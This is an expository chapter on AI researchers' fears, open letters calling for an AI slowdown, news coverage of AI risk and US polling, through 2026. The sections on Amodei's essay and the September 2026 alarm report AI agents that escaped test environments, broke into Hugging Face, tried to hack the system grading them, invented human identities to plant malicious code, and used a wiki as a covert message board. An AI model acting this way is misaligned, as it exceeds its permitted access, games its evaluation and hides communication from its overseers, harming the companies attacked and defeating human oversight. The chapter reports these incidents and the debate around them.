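Field's interviewees worried about automating their own jobs because of what might follow for everyone else. In the surveys of 2023 and 2024, AI researchers gave little sign of fearing for their own careers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked participants to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. The most popular category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work. The combined forecasts were 19 years until AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 years until it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

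In the London survey, 9 percent of researchers in companies named jobs as their main worry, compared with 7 percent of other respondents, and most of them probably meant jobs across society as much as their own. Fewer wrote about their own work or field. Loss of skills worried 2.3 percent, and one respondent expected to grow lazy by leaving work to AI. Others complained that leading research had moved out of the universities, or that only rich organizations could still afford the computers. Respondents answered in the summer of 2024, when AI could do far less of a programmer's or researcher's work than it can now.

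## Open letters and warnings from inside the industry

People who sign an open letter take more risk than those who answer an anonymous survey, because they give their names, and they usually demand something that calls for a response. AI researchers have signed such letters since 2015. By September 2026, most heads of the leading AI companies were publicly saying that their industry should slow down.

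### From a research agenda to a pause

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico. The resulting letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and an attached document listed problems to work on, such as proving that a program does what its designers specified. Hinton, Bengio, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed it. LeCun could sign it too because it did not call for anyone to stop anything. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Later letters called for things that one wealthy signer could not fund, and none achieved its aim as quickly.

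On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. Eight days later the institute published a second letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. If the labs would not stop, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Bengio, Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the early signers, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

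No lab paused in response to the letter. Altman said it lacked technical nuance, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Musk had registered his own AI company the month the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of large language models objected that talk of future superhuman minds drew attention away from workers and minorities whom AI companies were already harming. Still, the letter led reporters to ask AI executives about slowing down, and two months later senators asked Altman about it under oath.

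Hinton, who had not signed, left Google at the start of May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on his employer. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Its organizers kept it short so that people who disagreed about everything else could sign. More than 350 did at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The statement did not specify who should act or what they should do, but it made the subject respectable, because ministers and editors could no longer dismiss extinction as science fiction once the heads of three leading AI companies had signed.

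### The right to warn, and the outsiders' letters

A year later, the dispute was about what employees could say. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticize the company and losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, had refused to make the promise, even though his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. That same month Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

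On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signers asked AI companies for four things: no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to regulators, a culture that allows open criticism, and no retaliation against employees who go public after other channels have failed. Few people signed, but anyone could check whether a company had met the demands, which is not true of most AI letters. California later passed a law giving such employees some protection.

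The next two statements came mostly from outside the industry. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and over 100,000 others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and their companies kept developing AI.

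In March 2026 about forty organizations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which called for keeping people in charge of AI. They included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US federation of trade unions), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. Teachers and actors have jobs to protect, family groups worry about children, and Pause AI wants to prevent human extinction. Such a varied list can persuade a politician that the issue has supporters in both parties, but it is hard to trace any particular decision to the declaration.

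### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the companies' own staff took the initiative again. OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The other company was Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share code and models. About a week later, on July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety.

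The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not specify the tools, but one obvious candidate is a way to verify from outside how much computing power a company or country is using to train a model. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether rivals were keeping to an agreement.

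John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote next to his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why it matters whether a shared belief is also common knowledge. Suppose a hundred employees all think their company should slow down, but each will say so only after enough colleagues have. One will speak first, the second needs one other person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. All hundred end up speaking. But if the second employee also needs two others to go first, only the first speaks. An outsider then hears from one employee instead of a hundred, even though the employees are just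 as worried as before.

An open letter lets researchers voice concerns they would not raise alone, because organizers can collect names in private and publish them together. Someone willing to speak only alongside five hundred others can sign once five hundred have. The letter also gives reporters a number of signatories, some famous names and a date, which they need for a story and can't get from a general mood among researchers. If it makes a demand of a named person or body, reporters can ask for a response.

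Signing is even safer for employees when the chief executive signs too, but a signature is then weaker evidence of the signer's own views. OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter were defying management, while Anthropic employees who signed in July 2026 were agreeing with theirs, and a few may have felt that it would look odd not to sign.

### The week of September 8

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The posts reached over 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Letters seldom reach so many people, and Coxon had no co-signers. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported within hours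 that Hubinger, who was still running Anthropic's alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), had replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This reply probably mattered most, because a company can usually describe someone who resigns as disgruntled but could hardly do so when a senior colleague agreed in public.

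Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Calls for a slowdown had been growing for some months. In January, Amodei (2026) had still warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had led the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without evidence. In early June Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how large a role the US government should play. On the day of the July letter, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time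 to adapt.

In the essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other is an incident at Hugging Face in which, he writes, a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets unrelated to their assignment, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but he warns that a more capable one with the same faults might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

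Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Training would continue throughout, at a slower pace.

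In the essay, Amodei also explains why he thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so a lab that stopped would have had little to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from bacteria, and thinks that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weak for the other things he wants time for, which are public deliberation, outside evaluators and talks with other governments. None of these required a capable model. If governments and companies had started on them in 2023, they might have had evaluators and a treaty text ready by the summer of 2026. The argument can also justify endless delay, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

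Amodei's rivals replied the same day, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. About an hour later Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to admit outside evaluators too. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct", and pointed to his earlier proposal for an industry standards body. Mok thought the replies looked almost coordinated. They may have been, but Granovetter's model predicts much the same thing without coordination, because each leader had already said something similar and needed only a rival to go first.

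They meant different things by slowing down. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks take time. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump said the next day that "very negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. On September 14 Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea by September 17.

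The leaders went further that autumn. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei now wanted compulsory risk assessments and audits, a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to build the next one, and possibly a government power to block training or release.

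### What the leaders would and would not sign

Between 2015 and 2026, the main demand shifted from research, to a voluntary pause by companies, to government help in building the means to slow down together. The voluntary pause failed in 2023 because any company that stopped would have lost ground to those that did not, so the next demand had to address competition first. The July 2026 letter was milder than the 2023 letter in one respect, since it asked for the ability to slow down and left the decision for later. By contrast, people outside the industry asked for an outright ban in 2025.

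Until September 2026, heads of leading AI companies signed the statements that placed no immediate burden on their own companies. These called for research in 2015, for treating AI risk as a global priority in May 2023, and for tools that might be used later in July 2026. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the letters calling for a six-month pause, for employees' right to criticize their companies, or for a ban on superintelligence. They may have had good reasons each time. Amodei has explained the first refusal, and a ban lifted only when scientists broadly agree might never end. Still, a signature is best judged by what it commits the signer to do, and the evaluators that Anthropic promised in September were the first commitment in this series that placed a burden on the company making it.

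### Why letters often achieve little

The 2023 letter calling for a pause applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but it offered no measure of power, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. Another lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess which systems the letter covered. A specific limit on computing power, for example, would have been clearer, but it would have lost signers who thought the limit too high, too low or irrelevant. Other public warnings handled this trade-off differently. Hundreds of people signed a single general sentence in 2023, and thirteen signed a letter with four specific demands in 2024.

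People also sign open letters for different reasons, which cannot be inferred from their signatures alone. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signers of the pause letter to ask about their motives, and reported the replies in *Why They're Worried*. Relatively few feared that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival. Many were more troubled by how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to release products, or by what the products would do to public information. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen and signed to start a conversation. Reporters nevertheless often presented the letter as a warning of doom from a thousand experts. The sample includes only early signers who chose to answer, so we cannot infer from their replies what the other 30,000 thought.

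The comments beside the names on *Pacing the Frontier* give different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants to slow it for the sake of survival. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wants a US-supported effort to protect "the liberties of the free world". Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, is concerned about agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. They can all support building tools for slowing down, but they might disagree about using them. Someone who signed to keep democracies ahead may refuse to slow down unless China does too, while someone who signed for the sake of survival may support slowing down even if China does not.

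The main weakness of an open letter is that it cannot be enforced. The biologists who called in 1974 for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments were doing such work themselves, so they could start by stopping their own. Most people who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop. In 2026, those who did have one said they could not stop alone, though Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. A company's own promises are not much more binding. Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks, but it had removed the pledge by the time Coxon resigned, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

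Resignation is the one form of protest an individual can carry out completely, and it is believable because the person resigning usually gives up money. But as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), when an organization's strongest critics leave, it loses the people most likely to reform it from within. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, where he could continue the same research, and signed the July letter from there, while Coxon left the industry.

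### Are the warnings self-serving?

People often confuse two accusations against AI companies that warn of disaster, though a company could be guilty of only one. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could take over the world must be very powerful. The second is that the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, which means getting the state to write rules that serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

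There is some evidence that these warnings serve as advertising. In 2019 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, which brought it heavy press coverage, and then released it nine months later without any obvious harm. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A reviewer at Quartz thought Amodei's January essay also read as "a positioning statement". Investors who hear that a technology may be more powerful than the state can easily conclude that it is worth buying into.

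Regulatory capture depends on how the costs of rules fall on large and small companies. Suppose that compulsory tests and audits cost every company that trains a large model $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay half and probably never start training one. These figures are invented, but any large fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research group, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. In the same year, *Time* magazine found that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law while Altman toured the world asking for regulation. Karpf says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing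 it wants the government to require of others. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan of December 2026 regulatory capture.

The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that the fears are older than the products, and that professors with nothing to sell share them. Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth. These replies are good evidence against the claim that nobody issuing the warnings believes them, but few critics go that far. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but that his concern comes second to commercial ambition, since it was not enough to delay the sale of shares.

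Agreement between rivals settles less than the headlines in September suggested. If rules protect established companies from newcomers, all the established companies gain, so their agreement is to be expected. Economists would also call an agreement between competitors to produce new models more slowly a cartel, whatever its purpose. Meta's opposition is more informative, though it can be read two ways. Meta could easily afford to comply, so on the simplest version of the capture theory, Zuckerberg should have been in favor. But a slowdown also tends to preserve companies' relative positions, which gives a company that is behind a reason to resist it. Musk's company trailed Anthropic too, yet Musk agreed, though in a three-word post that committed the company to nothing.

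Private messages are better evidence of what insiders believe than public ones, because they aren't written for customers. In a May 2015 email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Both the worry and the rivalry with Google seem real, but the email was also partly a pitch, since Altman was proposing a project to a rich man known to fear AI. Minutes and messages between colleagues who were not asking each other for money would be better evidence, and courts or legislators could obtain them.

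Another test is what a company does when safety becomes expensive. OpenAI put off its sale of shares in September 2026, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. If that explanation is true, OpenAI accepted a real cost for safety, though companies also delay such sales for ordinary financial reasons. Anthropic's abandoned pledge is evidence that companies do not always accept such costs.

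A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have affected most start-ups. If large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out small competitors, as the capture theory holds, they had no reason to support this bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did oppose it. But Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. These positions are more consistent with a mixture of motives that differs from company to company than with any single theory of the industry.

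Someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still propose the remedy that suits their own firm, perhaps without noticing. The terms on which the evaluators would work therefore matter more than Amodei's sincerity. Karpf asks who would pay them, and expects that evaluators who share an office with far better-paid Anthropic employees will soon apply for jobs there. The essay's model is bank supervisors, who have power because the law puts them in the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. A company that fears its own models should be willing to accept inspectors whom it does not pay, cannot remove, and allows to publish their findings.

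## How news and fiction carry the fear

Few people read open letters or AI companies' incident reports. Most hear about them on a news program or in a post that a friend shares, after a journalist has decided which claim to report, whom to ask about it and which picture to use. Researchers study these decisions through content analysis. They collect a large set of articles, define categories, and have people or software sort the articles into them.

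### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

For decades, press coverage of AI was fairly favorable. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites work by Garvey and Maskal, who looked for a negative bias in *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018 and found none. Business sources strongly influenced what journalists wrote, and English-language articles focused more on expected benefits than on risks.

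*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, such as which benefits and drawbacks it mentioned and whom it quoted. The tone was mostly cautious, and the articles dealt more with present uses than with the future. They were more positive when only a product's developers or sellers discussed it. According to Corvinus University, where Vicsek works, the articles seldom mentioned mass unemployment, superintelligence or AGI, and journalists who did usually treated them as exaggerations. The coverage gave readers little sign that many machine-learning researchers took the danger of extinction seriously.

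OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI coverage in the three newspapers had declined after peaking in 2019, but it surged in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as someone making a statement, and found that the tone of coverage had become more cautious and even alarmist. A larger share of sentences mentioning AI also contained quotations or comments. The method cannot show that ChatGPT caused the shift, and the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction both appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release. The evidence on tone is also mixed, since Vicsek and colleagues cite a preprint in which positive coverage still dominated.

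João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable but its outcome as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because people who wanted to refuse the technology got little space. An alarming article can serve those companies as easily as an enthusiastic one if both assume AI will be built.

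### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

The best figures come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They downloaded 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI, from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the articles that reported harms or risks and sort those harms into categories. It found 16,312 such articles, and one article could count toward several categories:

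| Harm or risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic, including job loss | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Articles about harm mentioned economic trouble three and a half times as often as existential risk. About 62 percent of the downloaded articles reported no harm, because they either described only benefits or didn't discuss effects. Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,180 of all 42,853 articles, or 2.8 percent. That count includes articles about losing control of AI or about AI starting a war, so the share about extinction itself must be lower.

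These figures are approximate. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, which tilts the sample toward free outlets. GPT-4o also made mistakes. In the categories the researchers kept, it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had identified, but in some categories the coders disagreed with more than a third of the cases it flagged.

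The choice of categories also affects the results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, applied a different list to 12,385 articles from six countries. In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harm came first with 37.3 percent, followed by misuse with 31.1 percent. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" got 20 percent, but this category includes chatbots that work badly as well as loss of control, so the figure is not the share about loss of control alone.

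Outlets that a media-rating site rated as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets. In the American sample, right-wing outlets that covered AI safety wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-wing ones wrote about guardrails that users could easily bypass. This contrast is tentative because the American right-wing group contained only about 460 articles.

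Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that about 10 percent of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, against about 2 percent for climate change. If existential risk kept its earlier share of AI stories, it appeared in about one in 360 of all news stories. Meanwhile the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks reports of harm, recorded more coverage of AI incidents, but that coverage made up a falling share of all AI news.

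Much of the rest is business news, which is often positive. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies positive and 32 percent neutral. The impression that the press predicts only doom probably comes from remembering the most striking stories. Those stories may still have the most influence, since a warning that leads the evening news reaches more people than a hundred items about office software.

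### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from what AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people overlook data centers and military AI while they debate an apocalypse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its present harms, such as bias, or headlines about its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less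 concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

With a sample this large, finding no distraction effect is informative. If the experiments were of similar size, each group had roughly a thousand members. Comparing two such groups will usually detect a difference of one-eighth of a standard deviation, or about 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of one point. The experiments could have missed a smaller effect, but it would hardly justify the complaint. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* adds that Hoes, who called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, can't have been biased in its favor.

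The experiments did not test a different version of the complaint, that extinction crowds other AI risks out of the news and legislatures. Participants can say they are "very concerned" about every risk on a list, but a front page or a legislative session has limited room, so a story about extinction may well push out one about data centers. To test this, researchers would have to track what editors and committees drop when extinction is in the news. Participants also saw only a few headlines and answered soon afterward, so their answers may not reflect the effect of two weeks of saturation coverage.

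Concern does not always lead to action either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public lastingly. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, work better. Several of the researchers work in campaigning, and they were looking for messages that move people, not necessarily ones that describe the largest danger.

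### What fiction contributes

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a living creature and abandons it, and it takes revenge. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labor. Its manufactured workers take over people's jobs and then kill nearly everyone, so the play combines the fears of unemployment and extinction. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war against humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a nonfiction bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes an invented story of how a superintelligence might kill us.

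Fiction clearly supplies images that people use when they think about AI, but it is less clear that it changes what they believe. When Obozintsev, at the University of Delaware, asked people what they thought about AI, many of the answers drew on killer robots and threatening computers from films. In a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to think that the tools would take artists' jobs. They may already have been interested in technology, in which case their viewing explains neither opinion. In Obozintsev's experiment, articles that presented AI as progress or as a Pandora's box had some effect on positive emotions but no discernible effect on opinions.

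Joe Biden saw a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain some months before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, a White House aide, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Reed described Biden as already concerned, and Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months.

### The alarm of September 2026

Many of the incidents behind the alarm of September 2026 were weeks old by then. According to *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that AI agents had broken into its site, OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own, and Anthropic reported at the end of July that one of its models had attacked a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise.

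Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) collects the reports that followed. The British government's AI Security Institute described an agent that had invented human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that 700 agents had worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. In early September the public learned that OpenAI agents had also used an old German wiki as a message board, and that the company had apparently known for months.

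The story dominated the news only after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. On Monday, September 14, AI danger was the top story on the evening news of ABC, NBC and CBS, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). Journalists now had a young researcher who had given up his job, a senior colleague who agreed with him, and a chief executive who thought disaster could be six to twelve months away. These events had plenty of the drama and expert dispute that, according to Kasperson and colleagues, amplify a risk. A burst of alarm in February had started similarly. RealClearWorld reported that an essay by the founder of an AI company drew more than 60 million views in two days, and that two researchers at leading AI companies resigned with public warnings around the same time.

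The press then used polls to report on the alarm itself. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico survey beneath a picture of a skull. The survey had asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and a majority saw at least a moderate chance. People can believe that without being terrified, as many researchers who build AI seem to.

Journalists do not always make a warning bigger. Amodei had written that a swarm of agents might cause "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), gave the figure as "billions". It also gave sceptics considerable space. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test. John Thickstun of Cornell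 thought a takeover of the internet unlikely anytime soon because the best models need huge data centers to run. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in effect that an agent could rent computers from a cloud company that did not know who the customer was.

Much of the argument was about the word "rogue". Techdirt took the incidents seriously but said the word was clickbait that unhelpfully made software sound human. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that descriptions of AI as having a humanlike mind were present but not dominant, and that they varied more between outlets than between regions. Misra's objection to the word is fair, but it offers little reassurance, because the incidents are the kind of failure that researchers worried about loss of control expect.

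Opinion on the coverage did not split neatly between left and right. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, thought the alarm was overdue and urged readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, also distrusts large companies but thought the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Bonilla, of a conservative media watchdog, accused the networks of echoing "hysterical fears" to help the industry capture its regulators.

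Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the ten days of debate "absurd and irresponsible" and listed earlier warnings from the same people. OpenAI's 2019 warning about releasing GPT-2 is a good example, because the feared harm didn't occur. Sharp's other main example, Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs, is weaker because it was too recent to have been proven wrong.

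The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) was harsher, describing the press's interest in doomsday as a distraction from the collapse of American regulators in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that reporters had told the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. Coxon and Amodei had warned about more capable systems, and their arguments did not depend on consciousness. Bode was also selective about Coxon, stressing that the researcher had spent only four months at Anthropic. Coxon had trained models for three years, counting the time at OpenAI, and a writer could make the researcher look like a novice or a veteran by choosing either number. But Bode was right that much of the coverage rested on what a few insiders believed. Before ChatGPT, reliance on developers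 had made articles more optimistic, and now some of the same companies were raising the alarm.

Hussain goes further, suggesting that the companies timed their disclosures as a publicity campaign, and cites a *New York Post* investigation in which industry insiders said OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents. The chronology fits this poorly, since Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI did, and a company eager to frighten people would have had little reason to keep quiet about the wiki for months.

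By September 22, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) had complained in the *Irish Times* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Two days later, sixteen days after the resignation that set off the news cycle, Bode was already writing about the cycle in the past tense and concluded that "nothing changed". Near the end of the cycle, Coxon had appeared on Fox News and said that President Trump could make a good deal with China on AI.

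## How worried the public is

Long, comparable series of polls on AI are rare because most pollsters ask a question only once, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*. One of the few comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

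### Pew's yearly question

The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly changed since, with 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Only 9 percent are now more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

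The timing of the jump narrows down its causes. Pew surveyed people in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found almost no change from the year before. By the next survey, in the summer of 2023, millions of people had tried a chatbot, GPT-4 had come out, and the public had heard about the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Pew's figures cannot show which of these mattered most. A change of wording probably did not cause the jump. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in 2021 Pew gave a short definition first and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs". Yet the results for 2021 and 2022 are nearly the same.

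Since 2023 the national figure has been flat, but the age groups behind it have not. These are the percentages in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
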